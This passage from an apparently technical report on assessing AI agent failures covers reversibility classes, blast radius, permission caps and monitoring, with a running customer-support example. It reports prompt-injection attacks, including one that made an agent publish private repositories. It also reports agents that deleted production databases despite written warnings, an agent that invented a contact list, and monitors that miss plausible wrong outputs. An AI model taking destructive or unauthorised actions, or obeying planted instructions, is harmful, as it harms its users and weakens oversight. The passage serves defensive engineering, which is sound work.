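IBM also doesn't make clear whether its harm figures describe all incidents or only severe ones. It reports that 37% resulted in data exposure or a security breach, 33% in cascading system failures, 17% in compliance problems and 13% in a loss of trust. The average organisation had about 20 exposures or breaches in a year if these are shares of all incidents, but about three if they are shares of severe incidents. The press release lists most of the figures under severe incidents, while the report's chart appears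 to cover all incidents. The four shares add up to 100%, so IBM seems to have had no category for incidents that did no real damage.

### What the record leaves out

None of these sources includes the number of actions that went well, so they can't be used to calculate how likely a severe failure is. Sixty-two incidents would be far more worrying among ten thousand agents than among a hundred million. Anthropic's sample of tool calls, described in the first section, covers nearly a million actions but doesn't track any harm that followed.

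The IBM survey allows a very rough calculation of incidents per decision. The organisations expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than now, so they have about 1,200 today. IBM says each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At 200 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 88 million decisions a year, and 54 incidents would be one per 1.6 million decisions. At 2,000 a day, the rate would be one per 16 million. The uncertainty about what the executives counted as an incident is at least as large as this tenfold range, so the calculation illustrates what information is missing and is not an estimate that a company should adopt.

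As with the self-driving cars in the first section, comparisons of incident counts should account for the number of agents. IBM reports that organisations with controls built into their systems have 25% fewer incidents, and that they deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. If both figures compare the same two groups, the incident rate per agent is about 21 times lower with built-in controls. Alternatively, organisations with more agents may notice a smaller share of what goes wrong.

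Publicly reported failures are also a skewed sample. Lemkin's thread about the deleted database had almost 2.5 million views. A founder with a large audience, a deleted database and an apologetic message from the agent make a better story than a wrong entry in a customer record. Telukunta and colleagues say that public data overrepresents spectacular failures relative to silent ones. Halamish and Tokarev expect data exposure to be particularly under-reported, because a company may fix a leak quietly or never find out about it.

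This effect can greatly change the apparent mix of failures. Suppose 100 companies each run a copy of the support agent, and in an average year they have a total of 100 bulk deletions and 1,000 cases in which one customer's data goes to another. If half of the deletions become public but only 5% of the data leaks do, the public record will contain 50 of each, even though leaks happen ten times as often. So the 65 deletions and 22 exposures in Cyera's table are poor evidence that agents delete data more often than they leak it.

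Even well-known cases can be recorded wrongly, because collections tend to keep the first version of a story. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. On 28 May, a month after Railway had restored the database, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. An estimate of the cost of a bulk deletion based on either source would be too high. The $3 million figure for the deletion in the support example also assumes that the company recovers nothing. If the company could restore all 300,000 records within three days, and the interruption cost it $200,000, the deletion would cost no more in an average year than the data leaks do.

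## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

The cost of the support agent's bulk deletion depends mostly on whether anyone can restore the records, which a company can find out before the agent fails. To do so, the company lists every tool the agent can call and answers four questions about each one:

1. What earlier state does the system save, and is the copy complete?
2. Who can put that state back?
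3. How long does the saved copy last?
4. Could someone outside the company see the change, or act on it, before anyone reverses it?

Even an ordinary action like deleting a support ticket can be reversible or permanent, depending on the software and how the ticket is deleted. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, keeps deleted tickets for 30 days, during which administrators and staff with permission can restore them. Archived tickets don't appear in the list of deleted ones, so restoring them requires knowing their ID numbers and using the API. Zoho's *Using the Recycle Bin* gives a limit of 60 days for a competing product. Zendesk customers can also schedule automatic deletions, which GitLab's *Deletion schedules* warns are permanent.

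For the support agent, the list might look like this:

| Tool | What the system saves | Who can restore it | For how long | Can an outsider see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ticket | The previous queue | The agent | As long as the ticket exists | Usually not |
| Issue a refund | A record of the payment | Nobody, unless the customer pays the money back | No fixed period | Yes, the customer |
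| Send customer data | A copy of the message | Nobody | Never | Yes, the recipient |
| Delete customer records | A nightly backup | Database staff | 30 days | Usually not |

### Restoring and compensating

Some actions cannot be undone exactly, but a second action can make up for the first. Database engineers call this compensation. It comes from the saga, a technique that *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as splitting a long transaction into small ones and pairing each with an operation that undoes its side effects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The flight is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can recall the confirmation email.

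Researchers disagree about how to class a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues class emails as irreversible, as does Anthropic. The right class seems to depend on the content. A correction largely repairs a wrong delivery date but does nothing about the disclosure of another customer's address. A company that can't tell in advance which messages a correction would repair should class all outgoing messages as irreversible.

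### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi published the most detailed scheme in *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026). They drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What it means | Share of the 536 tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% |
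| R1: restorable | Exact restoration is possible | 5.8% |
| R2: compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | 3.4% |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | 7.3% |
| R4: irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | 21.5% |

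An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can provide the full record even when the other two conditions aren't met.

An action's worst effect determines its class, and any unrecognised call is R4. The class can also depend on a call's arguments (the details the agent fills in), so a narrow use of a tool can get a lower class than the tool as a whole. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering a class just because a call looks harmless. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can still call a function that changes data.

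Tools on MCP servers may already have labels that bear on risk. The standard's four yes-or-no labels cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. None of them covers how to undo a change. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the labels as hints that developers should not trust unless they trust the server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

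Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The translated class differed from their draft class for 118 tools (25%). It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that they rated R4 had a read-only label. The built-in labels cannot express compensation, so the two classes differed for all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

The draft classes may be wrong too. Sufi reviewed 150 of the 536 tools, rated 148, and agreed with the draft on 75 (51%). That figure understates agreement across the full list because the sample included every tool in the two small classes, R1 and R2, where most of the ratings changed. Weighting each class by its share of all the tools gives about 74% agreement. More importantly, Sufi kept 28 of 34 R0 ratings and 30 of 34 R4 ratings, but only one of 31 R1 ratings, and moved the other 30 R1 tools to a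 stricter class. People and AI models drafting such a list may assume too readily that an undo will work.

Neither percentage measures accuracy. Sufi, a co-author, approved most of the new ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. An AI system had also helped to draft the classes.

### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the classes would change how often an agent stops to ask a person. They used 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

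The paper compares several rules. The simplest requires approval before any action that writes something. The paper's own rule, the session guard, requires approval before any action in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
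|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Variant that treats web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the write rule and added only nine pauses. But it caught all 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is a reasonable precaution, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests, but it has little to do with whether someone can undo an action. The 29 attack actions also come from only some of the 47 runs in which the attack succeeded, because the researchers couldn't link the attack to a particular action in the rest.

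In each of the 1,112 recorded runs in which an agent served customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, the guard paused as often as the write rule. Presumably almost everything those agents could change was R2 or worse. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't support the hypothesis that the guard would reduce interruptions. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the action, or what the agent would have done next.

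### When an undo erases later work

In one set of recovery tests, Waghmare and Sufi tried to reverse an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

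Similar problems appeared in Git, which programmers use for version control. The agent committed a change, and then a colleague committed another. The usual undo, which goes back one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's there, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

In SQLite, a small database system, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. The undo deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed.

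In another SQLite test, the database's own rollback command could not undo an agent's change to a row because the tool had already made the change permanent. Recovery worked when the researchers had saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row was still as the agent had left it. If a colleague had since edited the row, that edit was kept.

Undoing an action is even harder when several agents share a system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with what the others have done.

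The tests were small, and the researchers chose them to probe particular claims about recovery. None involved two people writing at the same moment. The test set-up provided the backups and merges, because the classifier only checks that someone has declared and confirmed a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that all their labels are correct, that recovery is reliable in general or that the scheme reduces harm in real use.

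### Searching for an undo at run time

Instead of relying on a fixed class, software can look for an undo just before the agent acts. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that does this. A person first writes down what can reverse each tool's changes. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1. Compensation scores less, depending on what it loses, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

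Score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

A sequence whose steps score 1, 0.855 and 0 therefore gets 0. POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task reward, a measure of how well the agent did its job, in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest gains were 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the weaker models on the airline tasks. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks, with one falling from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked legitimate returns and exchanges there.

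It isn't clear that the search itself helped. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, the researchers removed the entries the search relied on, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. POLAR also never carries out the undo it finds, so a wrong entry can make an irreversible action look safe. Reward measures completed tasks, so the results don't show how much harm the system prevented.

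Reversibility is better used to decide how much care an action needs than whether to allow it. Issuing refunds is part of a support agent's job, for example, so blocking every action that can't be cleanly undone would stop much of its work.

### The share of tools and the share of calls

Zhai and colleagues propose a single number for a whole task, the reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that only read or that have an exact undo) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

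A company can calculate ρ, the reversible share of an agent's tools, before the agent runs. If moving a ticket is the only one of the support agent's four tools with an exact undo, ρ is 0.25. Adding six tools for looking things up would raise ρ to 0.7 without making any of the agent's existing actions safer. This happens because ρ counts every tool equally, a weakness it shares with error rates, which count every error equally.

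Zhai and colleagues also infer that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. This would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often, but real agents seem to use the ones with irreversible effects much less. Waghmare and Sufi rated 21.5% of tools as irreversible, while Anthropic's study of real use, from the first section, classed only 0.8% of calls as irreversible. The gap is large, though the two samples and definitions differ.

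The 0.8% figure is a poor guide for a support agent, though. Almost half of the calls Anthropic sampled were for software engineering, and because the company sampled individual calls, long coding sessions with many file edits count for more than short ones. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so if a support agent makes ten calls in a session and ends by emailing the customer, at least 10% of its calls in that session are irreversible.

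The overall share could also change as agents do more. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found that tools for taking action grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions.

### Moving an action into a safer class

Compensating for an agent's action always involves some loss, and Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner can't remove this loss once the agent has acted. The company has to change the tools instead, for example by adding a way to cancel actions or by leaving irreversible steps until last. Railway made this kind of change when it extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS incident.

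Software can apply the same idea to a whole task. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent's changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the whole task. Atomix, the system from the holiday example, also holds emails back. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

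That result assumes that someone has correctly labelled emails as irreversible and that something can recognise an invalid one. Mohammadi and colleagues leave checking a message's meaning to a separate component, which the company has to supply. Without that component, an outbox would delay a message containing the wrong customer's data but still send it.

### Classifying the support agent's failures

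The four failures fall into different classes, and two of them depend on the circumstances.

| Failure | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | R1 | The agent can move the ticket back |
| B: wrong refund | R2 or R3 | Whether the customer received too little or too much |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | R4 | The recipient has the data |
| D: bulk deletion | R1, R3 or R4 | The result of a restore test |

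A misfiled ticket is R1 as long as nobody outside the company has seen it in the wrong place. Merging tickets is riskier than moving them. GitLab's *Zendesk Ticket Basics* warns that a merge shares any attached files across the tickets. If the agent merges two customers' tickets by mistake, it may turn failure A into failure C.

If a refund is too small, the agent can pay the difference, so the mistake is R2. If it is too large, the company has to ask for the money back and the customer may refuse, so the mistake is R3. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so the company should classify the tool as R3, the worse of the two classes. A wrong refund is still not a severe failure, because it costs only $60 on average, and the company may sensibly decide not to pursue the money.

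No backup can undo failure C. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message and can warn the customer whose data it contained, which may limit the harm.

For failure D, the existence of a backup is weak evidence that the action can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored data. Even a purpose-built restore function may not always work. The one Yang and colleagues built returned applications to their earlier state in four of six trials.

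A restore test for the support agent would use a separate copy of the customer database. Someone deletes 300,000 records using the same command and permissions as the agent. Other staff then make ordinary edits to the remaining records. The person who would be on duty in a real incident restores the data, using only their normal access. The company notes how long this takes, how many records come back and whether the later edits survive. These results also help it estimate recoverability, ψ, from the first section.

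If the agent can restore everything itself, for example from a recycle bin, the deletion is R1. If the restore works but needs database staff, it is R3. If the restore fails, or if the agent's command also deletes the backups, the company should treat the deletion as R4 until it has fixed the problem and passed the test.

Such a test can easily leave out the later edits. The support agent handles about 2,700 sessions a day. If staff replaced the whole live database with a two-day-old backup, they would recover nearly all of the deleted records but lose any changes made in the roughly 5,500 sessions since then. Copying only the missing records from the backup would avoid most of that loss.

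## Working out how much one failure can reach

The restore test deletes 300,000 records because the support agent has permission to delete that many. This number is the agent's blast radius for deletions, and the company can work it out from the agent's permissions before anything goes wrong.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the next step needs a new authorisation. The definition in the first section is a little broader because it also allows for a rate limit or an alert employee stopping the failure. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the agent still holds the same credentials. Written warnings didn't stop the Replit agent or the PocketOS agent.

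The agent's past behaviour is also a poor guide to how much one failure can reach. The support agent handles about 114 sessions an hour, so in a normal hour it might open the records of 114 customers, but its permissions cover about 2,600 times as many.

### Listing what the agent can do

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tool endpoints, and any tokens it can pass to other agents.
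2. Follow each of these to anything that could give the agent more access or act on its behalf.
3. Count the records, accounts and money that each route leads to.
4. Repeat the count with the permissions that the agent never uses in normal work.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) offers a useful format for the list. It defines an agent's effective authority as all the operations the agent can cause, each paired with the resource it acts on, whether the agent acts directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading the customer table and deleting from it are then separate entries.

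Their example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs only two read-only tools, but the token unlocks roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every repository the user can access. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

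Indirect routes are easy to miss. Jarmak notes that an agent that can't delete a backup may still be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, retrieve a stored administrator token or ask a less restricted service to delete it. Even a routine-looking permission, such as the right to shorten backup retention, could remove every nightly backup if the agent changed the limit from 30 days to zero. If the support agent's database login included that permission, one failure could delete the customer records and the means of restoring them, and the bulk deletion would move from R3 to R4. Jarmak gives the example of PocketOS, where one token could reach both the database and its backups.

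For the support agent, the count might look like this:

| Route | Everyday use | Most that one failure could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool | Moves one ticket | Every open ticket |
| Refund tool | Refunds one order | The balance of the payment account, unless the payment provider sets a limit |
| Message tool | Sends a customer their own data | The data of 300,000 customers |
| Database login | Corrects one customer's details | Deletion of 300,000 records |
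| Backup settings, through the database login | None | All 30 nightly backups |

An assessment should count what an agent can read separately from what it can change, because read-only access limits changes but not disclosure. Withdrawing access later doesn't solve this, because information the agent has already read stays in its context, as Parkinson and colleagues observe.

It helps to note how many records one failure can affect, as well as the cost of a single case. At $10 a record, a bulk deletion of 300,000 records would cost $3 million, which is plausible. Multiplying the $20,000 cost of a single data leak by 300,000 gives $6 billion, which is surely too high, because much of the cost of investigating one leak would not recur for every customer.

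### Permissions that nobody uses

Most accounts have permissions they never use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 (just under 10%). About 45% of these overprivileged skills collected too much data, and the rest took unnecessary actions.

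Dormant permissions matter because an agent may start using them. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a dormant permission on a token meant for managing domain names.

The support agent might normally delete one duplicate record at a time. Counting only that use would give a blast radius of one record and a cost of $10.

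### Capping the bulk deletion

With every permission included, the loss from failure D is:

300,000 records × $10 = $3,000,000

If the company caps deletions at 500 records an hour, the most it can lose in an hour is:

500 records × $10 = $5,000

The agent would then need 600 hours, or 25 days, to delete everything, and the loss would grow by $5,000 an hour until someone noticed. The cap should rarely interfere with normal work, because even if the agent deleted one record in every session, it would delete only about 114 an hour.

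The cap has to be on the number of records, but many limits apply to something else. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits, from a sandbox around the process, through restrictions on files and networks, to caps on call rate and spending. A call-rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

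The cap also has to cover all sessions together. If each session had its own allowance of 500 records, and a faulty update made every session go wrong, the agent could delete about 57,000 records an hour, at a cost of $570,000. A cap inside the delete tool won't limit the damage if the agent's login can also remove the whole table. Enforcing the cap in the database blocks more of the ways the agent could bypass it.

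Jarmak recommends testing both what a limit blocks and what it allows. For the support agent, a tester would use the agent's everyday login to try to delete 501 records from a copy of the database in an hour. The database should block the last deletion. The tester would then switch to a login meant for approved clean-ups, which should let them delete the approved records but not remove the table or shorten backup retention. The company should repeat the test whenever someone changes a role, a permission or a tool.

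### A budget for agents that delegate

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget that stops the blast radius from growing as they do so. The company first scores each resource from 0 to 1. With the default weights, the formula is:

Score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope reflects how many people or systems the resource affects. A production database rated 0.9 for scope, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.8 for sensitivity scores 0.88.

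Each session starts with a ceiling, and every action uses up part of it. An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and enough budget left:

Score ≤ ceiling − amount already used

A sub-agent can't have wider permissions or a higher ceiling than its parent, and it inherits the amount its parent has already used. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of the parent's at each handoff. The table applies this rule to Muruaga's illustrative scores, with a starting ceiling of 1.0 and nothing used yet. It assumes all three agents have permission to use every resource.

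| Resource | Score | First agent (1.0) | Its sub-agent (0.7) | The next sub-agent (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
| Customer's personal data | 0.72 | Within reach | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email to an outsider | 0.78 | Within reach | Blocked | Blocked |
| Production database | 0.88 | Within reach | Blocked | Blocked |

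If the first agent had already used 0.40 on the team document, its sub-agent would have 0.30 left and could reach only the calendar entry.

Muruaga proves that reach never grows along a chain of delegation:

Reach of sub-agent ⊆ reach of parent

The theorem holds because the sub-agent has no permissions that its parent lacks and no more remaining budget than its parent. Its budget can't be larger because its ceiling is no higher and the amount already used is no lower. The parent can therefore reach anything the sub-agent can. The theorem allows the reach to stay the same at each handoff, so any shrinking comes from the settings, such as the 70% rule.

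The theorem assumes that trusted software outside the model enforces the permissions and keeps the running total, and that a resource has the same score for every agent in the chain. It holds even if the scores are wrong, but the company needs them to be correct. For example, if someone gave the production database the calendar entry's score of 0.14, all three agents could delete the database.

Even sensible scores are a poor substitute for counting what one failure can reach. The production database uses only 1.2 times as much budget as a customer's personal data, whereas deleting all the support agent's records causes 300,000 times as much loss as deleting one. The theorem also doesn't cover the combined reach of ten sub-agents working in parallel, and each new session starts with a new budget.

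Muruaga's system separately blocks certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing an outsider. A list of single permissions would miss the harm that these actions can do together. In a benchmark with 544 simulated data thefts, the full list of forbidden combinations blocked every theft, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga left out one pair. The same benchmark had 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, and 60.4% of them got past the full list because a single permitted action was enough. The bulk deletion also takes only one permitted action, so the support agent would still need its record cap.

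### Spread from one agent to another

An agent can also cause harm through other agents. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from an agent that doesn't have them. Language models are prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

Errors can spread even without a request. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model then created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

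*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a method for mapping the links between agents. A company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other, it draws arrows in both directions, because even a reply can carry a harmful instruction. An agent's reach includes the actions of every agent the company finds by following the arrows from it.

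To keep the map manageable, Parisel drops links that span only a small part of the organisation. The distance between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. For low-sensitivity resources, *d* is 0.5 if they are in different departments and 0.125 if they are in different teams of one department. A link stays on the map if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant permissions reaches a threshold the company chooses. Parisel also calls *d* a blast radius, but it measures organisational distance, so it can't replace a count of records or money.

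For example, the support agent's company might have a billing agent that reads support tickets and can issue account credits. If the link passes the threshold, those credits belong in the support agent's count, even though the support agent can't issue them itself. This is deliberately cautious, because an arrow means only that one agent could influence another, and the billing agent might well ignore a bad instruction in a ticket.

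### Many agents on one model

A company might try to limit the damage by dividing the work. If 30 support agents could each reach 10,000 customers, one agent could delete at most $100,000 worth of records. Suppose each agent made one bulk deletion a year on average, independently of the others. Three or more deletions would then fall on the same day about once in 31 years. But if all 30 agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, one faulty update could make them all fail on the same day, and the loss would be $3 million again.

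Nagaraj and Lee treat failures of agents on a shared model as almost perfectly correlated, so they add up the agents' potential losses without a discount for diversification. They want one limit for each agent's session and another for the whole group, because every agent can stay within its own limit while the total exceeds what the company can bear. They also want the inventory to include whatever the agents share, such as the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and the documents they look up.

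Using several different models helps less than it would if they failed independently. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for code from twelve models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

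Better models may make the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It is not yet clear whether this applies to customer service. But the AI Village agents came from several companies, and the invented list still spread among them.

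Using several providers protects a company if one has an outage or releases a bad update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, lists other shared risks that this does little to reduce, including a flaw in the widely used MCP standard and a court ruling that increases liability for many companies at once.

### The cost of narrow permissions

Reducing an agent's reach can also make it worse at its job. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this trade-off with tasks from an invented company. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure created by granting all 15 permissions. Limiting it to the permissions a classifier predicted it would need for each task removed 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21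 of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% includes the exposure removed by those mistakes. The weights are also crude, since the riskiest permissions count only three times as much as the safest.

Muruaga also found that, in tests with a live Claude model, the full system reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them.

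Missing information can be harder to spot than a refused action, because the agent may carry on without it. Jarmak cites one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. This is only one anecdote, but the support agent could plausibly have the first problem too. If it couldn't see earlier refunds, it might refund the same order twice. If this doubled wrong refunds to 6,000 a year, the extra cost would be $180,000.

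Jarmak proposes setting read and write permissions separately, so that an agent can see what it needs without being able to change it. During a customer's session, the support agent could read that customer's full history and no one else's. It would still see past refunds, but one session could expose the records of only one customer, down from 300,000.

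## Finding out how soon a failure would be noticed

With deletions capped at 500 records an hour, a bulk deletion costs the company $5,000 for every hour it runs. If staff notice after six hours and stop the agent at once, the company loses 3,000 records, or $30,000. If the deletion starts at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 am on Monday, the company loses 31,500 records, or $315,000. Both figures assume that the company can't restore any records. Without the cap, the agent might delete all 300,000 records in seconds, before staff could stop it.

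An assessment should measure three things separately:

- the chance that anyone notices the failure at all
- the delay before someone notices
- the chance that someone notices before the harm is final

People can get faster at finding errors without becoming more likely to find them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out an agent's task requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that measured only how long its staff took to find errors would have recorded an improvement in detection.

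Recoverability, ψ, depends on noticing in time, and the time available differs between failures.

| Failure | When the harm becomes final |
|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | When the promised reply time passes |
| B: wrong refund | When the customer refuses to return an overpayment |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | When the recipient gets the message |
| D: bulk deletion | When the last backup with the records expires, or immediately if the restore doesn't work |

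If the restore works, staff have a lot of time to notice the deletion. The capped deletion takes 25 days and the company keeps 30 nightly backups, so staff who notice on day 25 can still recover all the records. If they notice on day 40, the oldest backup dates from day 10. The agent had deleted 120,000 records by day 10, so $1.2 million of the loss is permanent.

### Why plausible mistakes escape alarms

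Standard monitoring looks for crashes, time-outs and error codes. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that run language models, calls failures that produce these signals "loud". A silent failure returns the web's normal success code, "200 OK", and passes every health check even though the result is wrong. If the support agent emails one customer's address to another, the mail server records a successful delivery. The database would also record each deletion as a success.

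Agents are also better at noticing loud failures. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that six models, all now fairly old, used in multi-step tasks. Some tools returned an explicit error, such as a time-out, and others returned a believable wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value.

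They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which the tool had worked. If these needless reports were just as common when there was a fault, the share of faults that agents really noticed is:

(reports with a fault − reports without) ÷ (1 − reports without)

This gives about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for wrong values. Telling the agent to check every result made no difference in the one model family where Kraishan tried it.

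A separate AI monitor may not do any better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, gave models the logs of 250 runs with planted faults and 25 without. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included the right fault among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had failed outright, but in only 4 of 25 with corrupted tool output and 1 of 25 where a safety check had wrongly approved a request. A wrong approval looks the same in the log as a correct one. Showing smaller models a fault-free run of the same task didn't help them identify corrupted output or wrong approvals.

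A language model sometimes turns an error into a believable report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent whose software saved error messages where it should have saved research notes. The model read the error messages and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and no alarm went off.

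People miss plausible mistakes too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Participants readily identified defects that made a check fail, but they often missed the ones that didn't, while remaining confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

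*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) concludes that a monitor needs something independent to compare a plausible wrong value with in order to catch it. For the support agent, software could compare the customer number in each outgoing message with the one for the session, each refund with the order total, and the number of customer records with the previous night's count. None of these checks requires judging whether the agent's work looks reasonable.

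Missing steps need a different check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all deletions of information. A list of required steps can make omissions easier to find. In Dubey's tests, a completion check caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently stopped early. A similar list for the support agent would reveal a skipped identity check.

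The chance of noticing a failure also depends on how much effort goes into checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with planted errors and limited how many lines of the source data it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A company that tests its reviewers when they have little other work may therefore overestimate how much they catch on a normal day.

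### Planting faults and timing the response

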